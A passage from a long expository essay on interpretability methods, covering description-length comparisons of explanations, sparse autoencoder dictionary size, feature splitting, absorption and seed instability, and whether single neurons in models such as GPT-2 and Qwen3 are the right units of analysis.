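Adding new pictures has the opposite effect to repeating old ones. Suppose ten new pictures join the original twenty, all thirty appear equally often, and 3 bits are still enough for the residual. For 10,000 images, the lookup table then needs about 52,100 bits, because it has ten more entries and each name is longer. The two-feature account still needs 50,200 bits, so it is again the shorter of the two.

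The four-feature list normally takes 200 more bits to state than the two-feature account and leaves the same residual. But if fur is correlated with particular types of object, knowing the type may reduce the residual from 3 bits per image to 2.5. Four kinds then give the shortest total description for between 400 and about 9,000 images. The number of kinds that gives the shortest description therefore depends on how much behaviour the explanation has to cover and how exactly.

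### Compressing real activations

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, applied this idea to sparse autoencoders. They estimated the cost of describing one activation as at most

*L*₀ × (*B* + log₂ *D*),

where *L*₀ is the number of active latents, *B* is the number of bits for each latent's strength and *D* is the size of the dictionary. Doubling the dictionary adds only one bit per active latent.

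*Interpretability as Compression* uses an existing autoencoder for GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The autoencoder has 25,000 latents, of which 65 were active at a time. With 7 bits for the strength of each active latent, it needed 1,405 bits for each token (a word or part of a word). Sending all 768 numbers in the activation directly would take 5,376 bits. The other extreme is a dictionary with one entry for every possible text of 128 tokens, which the paper puts at 13,993 bits. A reader of the forum version could not reproduce that figure, and a co-author explained that the team had multiplied by the 7 bits. The formula adds them, which gives about 2,006 bits.

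The autoencoder still has the lowest total, but the comparison makes it look better than it is, because it captures only 93% of the variation in the activations and the other two methods capture all of it. The comparison also doesn't show that 25,000 is the best size, since Ayonrinde and colleagues compared that size only with the two extremes.

They did not count the bits needed to store the dictionary. That is reasonable for the autoencoder, whose 25,000 directions take about 154 million bits at 8 bits per number, or 1.5 bits per token when spread over 100 million tokens. The dictionary of all possible texts would have more than 10⁶⁰¹ entries, and no amount of data could make its bits per token negligible.

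Ayonrinde and colleagues searched for the best dictionary size by training autoencoders of many widths on images of handwritten digits. They fixed the permitted error, rounded the latents' strengths to about 5 bits, and calculated the length of each code. An intermediate dictionary gave the shortest code, and its entries looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. Narrower dictionaries contained small fragments of digits, while wider ones contained nearly whole digits, much like the lookup table. Some of the wider ones also began to overfit, so the researchers had to stop training early.

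Later work on other image models has also favoured intermediate sizes. *Med-SegLens* (2026) compared dictionaries 8, 16 and 32 times as large as the activation, in models that outline structures in medical scans. The middle size gave the best balance between accuracy and interpretable features, although the researchers did not choose it by description length. *A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Dictionary Learning with Parsimonious Activation* (2025) instead discourages using many different entries across a whole dataset. On small photographs, this gave more accurate reconstructions with fewer entries than the usual penalty did.

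A larger change lets one entry cover more than one direction. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) groups directions into blocks, and an active block can contribute any combination of its directions. This saves bits because one label identifies a whole block. Picking 10 blocks out of 1,000 takes about 78 bits. If each block has three directions, picking the same 30 directions separately out of 3,000 takes about 239 bits. But larger blocks need more numbers to specify where in the block an activation lies.

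Fel and colleagues found that the shortest descriptions of DINOv3, an image model from Meta, used blocks of two to four dimensions. These blocks beat single directions at every dictionary size they tried. When they allowed up to 16 dimensions per block, the blocks still used only about three on average.

Fel and colleagues decided how much error to permit by degrading the activations until the model's performance suffered. The model classified images almost as well with 80% of the variation preserved, but it needed about 90% to estimate depth. An engineer who cares only about classification can therefore use a less exact dictionary than one who needs depth estimates.

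Blocks also change what counts as one kind. In an older image classifier, InceptionV1, individual neurons and latents each respond to curves at a narrow range of angles, while a single block covers every angle. Fel and colleagues conclude that the many separate curve latents are an artefact of the method. That is plausible, but counting dimensions instead of blocks still gives a total above one. Measuring the length of the code avoids this argument, because that length includes both the block's label and the position inside the block.

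### Simplicity among other virtues

Description length covers simplicity and accuracy, but researchers may want other things from an explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi combine criteria from four philosophical accounts of explanation into the Explanatory Virtues Framework. They were partly responding to a case in which two teams proposed contradictory mechanisms for how networks perform the same algorithmic task, though both explanations seemed valid.

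In this framework, *accuracy* is the probability that an explanation gives to the observed data, and *unification* measures how far an explanation is expected to connect separate observations. For the model that refuses and mentions the law, the one-state hypothesis gives each behaviour a probability of 0.1. It also gives 0.1 to both occurring together, which is ten times the 0.01 we get by multiplying their separate probabilities. Its unification score is therefore log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, for each reply with both behaviours. The hypothesis of two independent states scores zero because it does not connect the behaviours.

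Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply the framework to four methods, scoring how well each takes a virtue into account. A method can score well and still produce a poor explanation.

- **Clustering** sorts inputs or activations into groups and explains each by a typical member. Researchers can control its simplicity by choosing the number of groups, but it is usually not very accurate for a complex model.
- **Sparse autoencoders** do well on accuracy. Measuring description length earns full credit for simplicity, whereas counting active latents earns only partial credit. Using the same dictionary for every activation gives them some ability to explain observations together.
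- **Circuits** do well on accuracy, including accuracy under interventions. Researchers also try to leave out unnecessary components. Unification is poor, because most studies explain one task at a time and pay little attention to how circuits combine.
- **Compact proofs** turn an explanation into a mathematical guarantee of how well the model performs. They reward accuracy and simplicity directly, since a better explanation should give a tighter guarantee with less computation.

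The network that adds three digits shows how a compact proof can save work. Checking every input takes 1,000 runs. If the activations at *L* depend only on *x* + *y*, and nothing else carries *x* or *y* forward, a proof needs only 290 checks. The first 100 confirm that each pair of *x* and *y* produces the right sum at *L*, and the other 190 confirm that the rest of the network handles every combination of the 19 sums and 10 values of *z*. If the explanation were wrong, the shortcut would fail, so here the shorter proof depends on the mechanism. Nobody yet knows how to get informative guarantees this way for much larger models.

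Ayonrinde and Jaburi also write that switching autoencoders from sparse activity to description length solved the problem of choosing a width in a principled way. An experiment on handwritten digits can't support so strong a claim, and Ayonrinde helped to develop the method. Both authors acknowledge that the right measure of simplicity for interpretability is still an open question.

### The shortest code and the mechanism

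The invented example assumed that each entry takes 100 bits. If each takes 10, the totals for 1,000 images become 5,020 bits for two features and about 4,520 for the lookup table, so the lookup table is now shorter, although the network and the images are the same. A standard theorem limits how much a change of programming language can affect the length of the shortest program, but the limit can easily be larger than the difference between two explanations. The freedom to choose a language also allows Lewis's predicate F, which turns any theory into one short axiom.

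A short code can also be hard to understand. Gauderis and colleagues therefore add the number of bits needed to describe a model's parts to the number needed to explain those parts to a person. A new decomposition that removes 300 bits from the first number and adds 500 to the second makes the explanation worse. They prove that compression improves explanations if the code always gives shorter descriptions to models that are at least as easy to interpret, but someone has to design such a code, and the number of bits needed to explain the parts varies from person to person.

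The best code depends on which inputs the model receives, which is a bigger problem for anyone who wants kinds that play a causal role. Ayonrinde and colleagues show this with two features that sometimes occur together. In the egg and cube setting, suppose half the images are red, half are eggs, and colour and shape are independent. Coding "red" and "egg" separately takes 2 bits per image. Adding an entry for "red egg", and using the other two entries only for red cubes and blue eggs, takes 2.43 bits. The extra entry isn't worth adding, but training for sparse activity would favour it because it reduces the average number of active entries from 1 to 0.75.

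Now suppose that 45% of the images are red eggs, 45% are blue cubes, and the other two types make up 5% each. The list with "red egg" takes 1.57 bits, compared with 2 for the list without it. The network's weights have not changed, and reversing *c* still turns a blue egg into a red one.

A better code removes the advantage of the extra entry. The sender can give the colour first and then the shape, using a shorter codeword for the shape that usually goes with that colour. This takes 1.47 bits and needs only the original two features. Ayonrinde and colleagues make a similar proposal for concepts such as "animal" and "bird", where the sender mentions birds only after saying there is an animal.

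Compression also counts variation in an activation whether or not the model uses it. An autoencoder can use many bits to describe a property that has no effect on the output. It can also omit a faint direction that controls refusal, if that direction accounts for very little of the variation. Researchers can reduce this risk by replacing the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions and measuring the error in the model's predictions. Gauderis and colleagues would go further and measure accuracy on interventions, so a code would have to correctly predict the effect of reversing *c*.

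Another approach is to compress the network's weights. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) divides the weights into components that add up to the original network, and looks for components that are simple and only a few of which are needed for each input. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) argues that when a method imitates a layer with simpler functions, those functions are hard to relate to the weights that do the computing, and that dividing the weights themselves avoids this problem. In the egg and cube network, such a method would have to account for the weights that combine colour with shape, however many red eggs were in the sample. The mix of inputs can still affect the result, because the method counts how many components each input needs.

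## How many features sparse autoencoders find

Researchers need a method for finding candidate kinds of state, however strongly they prefer explanations that posit fewer. For language models, they have usually used sparse autoencoders, and many once hoped that a large enough one would find every feature a model has.

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a small language model with a single layer of 512 neurons, one of which responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 latents on that layer and found latents that responded to much narrower categories, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences. They conjectured that an autoencoder with unlimited latents would find an idealised set of features, and that smaller ones merge similar features from that set. In 2024, Anthropic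 researchers trained an autoencoder with 34 million latents on the company's Claude 3 Sonnet model and suspected that orders of magnitude more features remained to be found.

The *strong feature hypothesis* holds that every variable in a network's computation is a direction in activation space and stands for something a person could understand. If this is true, a complete list of these directions would fully describe the model, and the number of sparse kinds would be the number of directions on the list.

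### Reading off a count

An autoencoder's dictionary size might seem to be the number of features it has found, but researchers choose that number before training starts.

The number of *live* latents, meaning those that activate at least occasionally, mostly depends on the dictionary size. Silent latents waste capacity, so many training methods revive them. A dictionary with 50,000 latents could therefore have far more than 10,000 live ones even if the layer had only 10,000 features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about 0.1% of latents were silent in its fully trained dictionaries, which had tens of thousands of latents.

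The reconstruction error should stop falling once the dictionary is complete. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2, doubling the size each time from 768 latents to 98,304. The error fell at every step, from 2.72 to 1.14, though the first doubling reduced it by 18% and the last by only 6%. These dictionaries therefore don't show how many features the true list contains. The strong feature hypothesis could still be correct, since that list might have more than 98,304 entries.

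### Missing entries and composite entries

Larger dictionaries often have several features where a smaller one has a single feature. Researchers call this *feature splitting*. In the smallest dictionary of Bricken and colleagues, one latent responded to base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. A dictionary with 4,096 latents had three for base64, one responding mainly to letters, one to digits, and one to strings that encode ordinary text. A dictionary with 16,384 latents had many more.

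Some of these splits match real differences in the model's predictions. Two neighbouring digits normally share a token, so a single-digit token is a sign that the next token won't begin with a digit. The digit latent lowers the probability that the model assigns to next tokens that do.

Leask and colleagues developed *stitching* to test whether larger dictionaries add new features or only split old ones. They inserted a single latent from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and measured the change in reconstruction error. If the error fell, the latent carried information the smaller dictionary lacked. If it rose, the latent duplicated information the smaller dictionary already had, and they could instead replace the corresponding older latents with the new one.

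Latents of the new sort usually had no close match in the smaller dictionary. Leask and colleagues measured closeness by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for two parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, and set the threshold for a match at 0.7, or about 45 degrees. Of the 1,536 latents in their second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no match in the smallest. On text that activated one of these, which responded to the phrase "make sure", the smaller dictionary's error rose by 0.59 and the larger one's by 0.29. The smaller dictionary was therefore missing some entries altogether, as well as merging others.

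Adding latents may not eliminate every reconstruction error. Engels (2025), in *Towards More Interpretable AI With Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the tokens autoencoders reconstruct badly are largely the same whatever the dictionary size.

Larger dictionaries also combine features. The penalty on activity should lead to this in the eggs and cubes example, because one "red egg" latent incurs a smaller penalty than separate latents for colour and shape. Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder, a *meta-SAE*, on the latent directions of the first. It rebuilt each of 49,152 latent directions from GPT-2 using about four "meta-latents" from a dictionary of 2,304. The latent for Albert Einstein broke up into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E.

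A language model that saw only the descriptions of the parts could pick the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary of about the same size. But the meta-SAE accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions, so "Einstein" may well contain something the parts leave out. The result concerns the geometry of the dictionary and doesn't show that GPT-2 builds its representation of Einstein by adding up those parts.

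### Latents with holes in them

A sparse autoencoder can have the right number of latents and still represent the wrong features. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) showed this in *A is for Absorption*, using four made-up features and an autoencoder with four latents. The autoencoder recovered all four features when they occurred independently. The researchers then changed the data so that feature B, present 5% of the time, occurred only when feature A, present 25% of the time, was also present.

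The autoencoder now learned one latent for "A without B" and another for "A and B together". This rebuilds the data perfectly and lowers the average number of active latents for the pair from 0.30 to 0.25. Chanin and colleagues call the effect *absorption*, because the latent for the specific feature has absorbed the general one.

Researchers found a real case in an autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. One latent appeared to track whether a word starts with S, but it did not activate on "short". A latent for the word "short" activated instead, and its direction contained a small "starts with S" component. When the researchers removed this latent, the model became much worse at naming the first letter of "short". When they took out the "starts with S" component first, removing the rest of the latent had no significant effect. The model was still using the information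 that "short" starts with S, but the autoencoder had put that information in a latent labelled as the word "short".

Absorption occurred in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds released by other researchers, and it was more common in wider and sparser ones. An accurate label for the first latent would be "starts with S, except for 'short' and some other words". This resembles the gerrymandered groupings that a causal test was supposed to exclude, but the latent passes such a test whenever it is active.

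Latents also miss text they should respond to for reasons other than hierarchy. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new passages similar to those that activated a latent, then checked whether the latent responded to them. Among the latents they sampled from a dictionary of a million, 1,347 were easy to interpret. Of these, 82 responded to half the new passages or fewer, and 23 to a fifth or fewer. Most latents responded reliably, but average reliability fell as dictionaries grew in all seven types of autoencoder tested. Human judges rated 79% of the passages that failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from the originals, so bad imitations don't explain the result.

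### Different runs, different lists

Training an autoencoder starts from random numbers set by a *seed*. If the method uncovers a fixed list of features, changing the seed should change only their order.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in the random seed, then matched their latents as closely as possible. In autoencoders with about 131,000 latents, trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents had a close counterpart in the other run. The figure was 42% for autoencoders with 32,768 latents trained on a smaller model, Pythia 160M. Many of the unmatched latents were easy to interpret, so each run had missed some intelligible features that the other had found.

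Across nine runs on the smaller model, about 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary, or roughly 11,500, appeared in no other run. Merging the nine dictionaries would therefore give more than 100,000 latents that appeared only once, about three times the size of any single dictionary. The share of one-off latents fell slowly as Paulo and Belrose added runs, and the trend suggested that it would level off above zero.

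Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found more agreement between runs in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and counted how often each latent in one run had a close match in the others. About 52% of latents recurred in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% recurred in at most 5%. The smaller dictionaries probably explain part of the difference from the Llama results, since Paulo and Belrose found that agreement drops as dictionaries grow.

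The unstable latents were also active less often, on 0.18% of tokens on average compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and many responded to word fragments or punctuation. Removing them damaged GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable latents, even when the researchers removed four times as many.

Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that different runs often find the same region of activation space but divide it along different axes. They tested this on artificial data with 80 unrelated features and 20 that all lay in one plane. The 80 unrelated features reappeared in almost every run, but the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although there was some agreement between runs on the plane itself.

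The evidence for this account is weaker in GPT-2. The unstable latents there spread over the equivalent of about 450 to 500 of the layer's 768 dimensions, and latents from different runs could easily occupy the same region when it is that large.

Even a latent that recurs in every training run may be a composite or have exceptions. Absorption follows from the training penalty, so every run could produce a "starts with S" latent that fails to activate on "short".

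### Controls with random numbers

A latent might also match a property of the text that the network did not compute. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same average size and spread, trained autoencoders on the resulting activations, and scored the latents automatically. To score a latent, one language model describes it from examples of text that activates it, and then a model uses the description to predict where else it is active.

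Latents from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained ones, especially in the larger models. A random network still produces much the same activations each time it reads the word "cat", so an autoencoder can find a clear "cat" latent even in a network that has learned nothing. As a control, the researchers kept the trained weights but gave each word a new random code every time it appeared, and the scores dropped almost to chance.

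In the random networks, each latent tended to respond to only one or a few tokens at every depth, whereas in the trained networks latents responded to more varied tokens in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract features. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a random GPT-2, they also found a far smaller share of stable latents, meaning those that recurred in nearly every run. Counting interpretable latents therefore overstates what a model has learned. Counting stable latents instead should reduce the overstatement.

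Korznikov and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders on artificial activations, so the true features were known. They generated the activations from 3,200 features in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time and some far more common than others. They then gave four types of autoencoder exactly 3,200 latents and the correct number of active ones. All four explained about 71% of the variation in the activations. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, or fewer than 300, and nearly all of these were common ones. The fourth recovered 43%. On this evidence, an autoencoder can have the right number of latents and reconstruct activations reasonably well even when most of its latents don't match true features.

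They also trained "soft-frozen" autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B, in which each latent's direction had to stay within about 37 degrees of its random starting point. These nearly matched fully trained autoencoders on interpretability, scoring 0.88 against 0.90. They did as well as fully trained ones on a test of editing facts, in which researchers try to change, say, the country a model assigns to Paris without changing the language it assigns to the city.

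The soft-frozen comparison is weaker evidence against sparse autoencoders than it first appears, because directions that can move 37 degrees still have plenty of room to learn. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the directions completely, the dictionaries accounted for 58% of the variation, compared with 85% after ordinary training, and were clearly worse at editing facts. Even the fully frozen dictionaries could do well on some tests, because among tens of thousands of directions, a few will line up with almost any concept by chance.

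### Duplicates among the busiest latents

If a dictionary has more latents than the layer has concepts, the surplus latents can be wasted or duplicate others. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) looked for such problems in more than 600 autoencoders. They argue that latents should ideally match concepts one to one, and that averages over a whole dictionary hide departures from this ideal because a few latents supply a disproportionate share of the activation. In a typical dictionary with thousands of latents, the ten most frequently active supplied about 8% of the total.

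They ranked latents by their share of the activation and tested how well a written description of each one predicted its behaviour. A language model read the description, then ranked three passages by how strongly they activated the latent. It got the order exactly right 61.8% of the time for the top quarter of latents and 64.1% for the rest, compared with 17% for guessing. The gap is small, and two of the seven types of autoencoder showed no significant difference. Still, it is disappointing that the most influential latents were no easier to describe than the rest.

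Duplication was a clearer problem. Latents in the top quarter had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates as the average latent, judged by the directions they add to the activation. Some pairs showed what Zhang and Wang call *feature sharding*, in which two latents respond to different contexts but have nearly the same effect. In one dictionary for Pythia 160M, one latent responded to "the" and another to possessives such as "whose". They were active together only seven times out of several hundred activations. Yet adding either latent's direction to the model's activations raised the probability of the same next word by a similar amount and had almost the same overall effect on the model's predictions.

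We would count two kinds here if we classified latents by what triggers them, but one if we classified them by their effects. Armstrong's test identifies properties by the powers they confer, so it favours counting only one kind.

### What the repairs do to the count

One response is to train coarse and fine features together. A *Matryoshka* autoencoder arranges its latents in ordered groups. The first group has to reconstruct the activation alone, then the first two groups together, and so on up to the full dictionary. This should discourage absorption. If the latent for "short" is in a later group, the early latents have to represent the word without it, so the "starts with S" latent has to activate on "short" too. A single dictionary then gives several feature counts, such as 1,000 broad features or 16,000 narrow ones, depending on how many groups the user includes.

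Gerasimov and colleagues tested a related design that nests the number of active latents instead of the size of the dictionary. They compared it with the standard design, which penalises the strength of the latents, and with the popular TopK design, which keeps only a fixed number of the strongest latents for each token. All three had 16,384 latents, of which 62 to 64 were active at a time.

| Design | Variation explained | Latents in nearly every run | Latents in almost no other run |
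|---|---|---|---|
| Standard penalty | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| Nested | 88% | 72% | 3% |

Nesting made the list considerably more reproducible, with a small loss of accuracy. But in the experiment by Korznikov and colleagues on artificial data, the Matryoshka autoencoder, which is nested, was among the three that recovered only 7–9% of the features. It found more features of medium frequency than the other two, but missed some of the most common ones. Zhang and Wang also found that its most often active latents were harder to describe than the rest, by about four percentage points.

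Another way to get a steadier list is to pool the latents from several runs, remove near-duplicates and keep those that recur most often, though the researcher still decides how many to keep. Gerasimov and colleagues found that a dictionary of 16,384 such latents was almost as accurate as an ordinary one after brief further training.

Another fix is to drop the assumption that each feature is a single direction. Engels showed that language models represent days of the week and months of the year as points on circles, and that these circles affect what the models do. A circle lies in a plane, so describing it takes two dimensions. An autoencoder's latents can't be negative, so it needs at least three to cover every direction in the plane. For the months, it could also use twelve, one for each, and the penalty on activity favours this because only one latent would then be active at a time.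 The circle of months can therefore be counted as one feature, two dimensions, or three or twelve latents.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) extends the point to other curved shapes, or *manifolds*. An autoencoder can capture a manifold with a compact group of latents that together span it, or tile it with many latents that each cover a small region. Tiling would explain some feature splitting, since a larger dictionary can use smaller tiles. Using blocks of two to four dimensions, which gave the shortest descriptions of DINOv3, is an attempt to count each shape once.

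Averaging over a whole conversational turn reduces the number of latent activations to read. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, averaged a model's activations over all the tokens in a message and trained an autoencoder on the averages. If 50 latents are active on each token, a 500-token reply produces 25,000 latent activations, compared with 50 for the averaged version. When the model gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it (the correct answer is 88), the strongest per-token latents concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest averaged latent concerned wrong answers to number puzzles.

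A language model judge preferred the averaged latents as a description of the whole message 77% of the time. They were less useful for picking a message out of ten (74% correct, against 95% for ordinary latents), because ordinary latents often contain specific words from the text. These are early results on a single model, but they suggest that the size of the unit of text affects which kinds appear on the list, as well as how often each appears.

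### An artefact of the tool, or a hierarchy

On one reading of this evidence, the list of latents is an artefact of the autoencoder. Researchers choose how many latents it contains, the sparsity penalty produces composite latents and gaps, and many of the rarer latents depend on the random seed.

The strong feature hypothesis has further problems that better training would not remove. A network might use an internal counter to track how often it has repeated a step. The counter would be a real variable in the computation but would match no property of the text, so researchers who label latents by the passages that activate them would struggle to recognise it. A network may also follow a rule without representing it anywhere. Dennett argued that not all knowledge is explicit, and a chess program could move its knights correctly because many circuits work together, with no state that stands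 for the rule about knights. A larger dictionary would not help in that case, because there would be no direction for the rule.

The other reading is that features form a hierarchy and a dictionary captures them at some level of detail. "Dog" divides into breeds, and "dog" is no more the true feature than "greyhound" is. Paulo and Belrose favour this view. They describe feature discovery as a search for useful ways to divide activation space into categories, which can then be divided further. This view fits the base64 latents well, and it explains why the parts of large-dictionary latents resemble the latents of small dictionaries.

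Latents don't form a simple tree, though. Bricken and colleagues saw them merge as well as split when dictionaries grew, and "Einstein" belongs under scientists, Germany and words that begin with E. The hierarchy also doesn't explain why two latents with different triggers should have the same effect, or why nearly random directions score so well. The artefact reading explains those findings better, but it doesn't easily explain why half of GPT-2's latents recur in nearly every run and largely disappear when the network is random. These stable latents are reasonable candidates for sparse kinds if they also pass causal tests. The evidence for most of the others is much weaker.

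Leask and colleagues leave open whether canonical units exist and advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes on the task at hand. Researchers can also rank the sizes by description length for a given body of text. A smaller dictionary is a reasonable place to start for catching every harmful request, because that task needs a broad latent that misses few cases. Finding out whether a model distinguishes one chemical element from another takes a larger dictionary, because a small one may have no latents for individual elements.

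## Whether single neurons are the right units

If a network's own neurons were the right units, researchers would not have to choose a dictionary size. GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, has 307,200 neurons in its MLP blocks, a number OpenAI's engineers fixed before training began. Researchers would not need to train a second network to find the units, so there would be no reconstruction error, and the list of units would not change with an autoencoder's seed. The number of neurons is a property of the model rather than of the tool used to study it, although it is still partly arbitrary because the engineers could have built a wider network.

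An MLP neuron computes one number at each position in the text. The MLP block multiplies the neuron's fixed output vector by this number and adds the result to the *residual stream*, the running total that later layers read. We can therefore describe a neuron by what activates it or by what it adds. In many recent models, the number can be strongly negative or strongly positive. Negative and positive values add opposite vectors, so researchers often count a neuron's negative and positive *poles* separately.

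### The cat and car neuron

By 2020, Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues had found a neuron in InceptionV1, the image classifier with the curve neurons, that responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. "Cat or car" looks like the kind of disjunction that Armstrong refused to count as a universal, and the neuron became the standard example of a unit that responds to unrelated things. The same group described a circuit in which a car detector seemed to spread its signal over several dog neurons, which they took as a sign of superposition.

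Neurons looked harder to interpret in language models. When Bricken and colleagues rated the neurons of their one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14, the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. They concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, and much of the field turned to sparse autoencoders.

### Circuits made of neurons

A neuron can be hard to label and still have an identifiable role in a task. Arora and colleagues therefore asked how few neurons a model needs for a task, whether or not people can interpret them. Their main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 459,000 MLP neurons. The model should assign a higher probability to "are" than to "is" after "The parents", and to "have" than to "has" after "The secretaries near the cars".

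To test a circuit, they kept its neurons running normally and set all the others to their average activity. *Faithfulness* is the share of the model's preference for the right verb that remains. Suppose the preference is 5 in the intact model, 1 when every neuron is set to its average, and 4.8 when only the circuit runs normally. Faithfulness is then (4.8 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.95. They also ran the reverse test, setting the circuit's neurons to their averages and leaving the rest running normally. If the circuit contains all the relevant neurons, the preference should then fall to about 1, the same as when every neuron is averaged.

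Arora and colleagues estimated each neuron's importance from gradients, which measure how much a small change in the neuron would change the preference, because trying every neuron separately would take hundreds of thousands of runs. The usual method, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient over several steps between two inputs, such as "The parent" and "The parents". They got better results from RelP, which needs only one step. RelP replaces each nonlinear operation with a linear one that gives the same output on the current input. For example, one operation multiplies *x* by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on *x*. At *x* = 2 that number is about 0.88, so RelP treats the operation as 0.88*x*. A neuron's score is its gradient in this simplified model times the difference in its activity between the two inputs. If its activity rises from 1 to 3 and each unit adds 0.2 to the preference,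 the score is 0.4. They used the simplified model only to select neurons, and tested faithfulness on the original model.

With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both tests, and circuits made of autoencoder latents had to be about the same size. Earlier comparisons had favoured autoencoders partly because researchers measured the MLP block's output, where the contributions of all its neurons are already mixed together. Measuring the neurons before this mixing made the circuits about 100 times smaller, even with the older scoring method.

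Arora and colleagues count a neuron twice if it matters at two positions in the sentence, so there may be fewer than 200 distinct neurons. But the circuits contain only MLP neurons. The attention heads that carry information from the subject to the verb keep working throughout, so these neurons are not the whole mechanism.

Arora and colleagues also traced how the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. The method picked out 257 neurons. They chose 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. On most of 50 such questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state. This is good evidence that some single neurons have an intelligible role, but it is weaker evidence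 about the 234 neurons they did not choose. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Cammarata's change of mind

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, withdrew his earlier reading of the cat and car neuron. He had seen its images hundreds of times before he spent a few seconds wondering what one thing they might show, and he decided it was a V shape. The neuron also responds to foxes' faces, V-shaped flames and the corners of pool tables, and round shapes suppress it. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that he revised the essay on 30 October to make clear that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common.

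"V shape" is a better description than "cat or car" for the same reason that two features were better than four for a purple egg. It predicts the neuron's response to a pool table, which the disjunction doesn't. Testing descriptions on new cases matters because an ingenious observer can find a theme in almost any list. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* imagines a neuron that is active for red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin. The list seems random until someone notices that everything on it comes from Italy. We should believe that the neuron represents Italian goods only if it also responds to Italian goods not on the list and ignores German sports cars.

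Cammarata thinks that most apparently mixed neurons result from what he calls *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron grows related offshoots during training. One neuron in a language model first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and later to "do it yourself". Superposition would make such a grouping uninformative, but here each step has a reason, even though "do it yourself" doesn't contain "iy". Armstrong's games were linked in the same way, and he denied that they had to share a single universal. So someone could accept Cammarata's history of the neuron and still count two or three kinds of internal state.

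He also found that almost none of the neurons in the original InceptionV1's last layer were interpretable, but 99–100% were after he changed the architecture in ways that help deep layers learn, while keeping the size and training data the same. He trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small ones had a single neuron for many kinds of car, and the large ones had separate neurons for specific cars. So the list of kinds of internal state grows with the network, much as a list of latents grows with the dictionary, but here the splitting happens in the model itself.

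### What the percentages measure

In the essay, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba, have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. For GPT-2 XL, Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a figure of about 70%, based on a random sample of 500 neurons. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI interpreted only 1.7% of the same model's neurons.

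The 1.7% and 70% figures measure different things. In the 2023 project, GPT-4 wrote a short description of each neuron and then used it to predict how active the neuron would be on each token. For 1.7% of neurons, the predictions had a correlation of at least 0.7 with the real activity. The 70% is the share of neurons that Cammarata, with the help of AI tools, judged to have one main meaning. Such a neuron could easily fail the 2023 test if its meaning is hard to put into words, or if the description leaves out how strongly the neuron will respond. Sampling error is minor, at about four percentage points either way for a 70% estimate from 500 neurons. A fair comparison would need new descriptions of the same neurons, scored by the 2023 method.

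The Qwen figure is also complicated because it counts each neuron's positive and negative poles separately. A neuron that adds one concept when positive and an unrelated one when negative counts as two clean poles, but it would be one mixed neuron in a count of whole neurons.

Cammarata acknowledges that his results depend heavily on how strong a neuron's activity must be to count. A neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so it looks less specific if weak activity is included. If he counts only strong activity, about 97% of the neurons he has looked at closely are not arbitrary mixtures, though these samples are small. Some of the Titanic neuron's activity also looked unrelated when it in fact came just before the word "boat", because his tool checked only the preceding text. He doesn't think it is important to settle on a single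 score, and he included one because early readers wanted a rough number.

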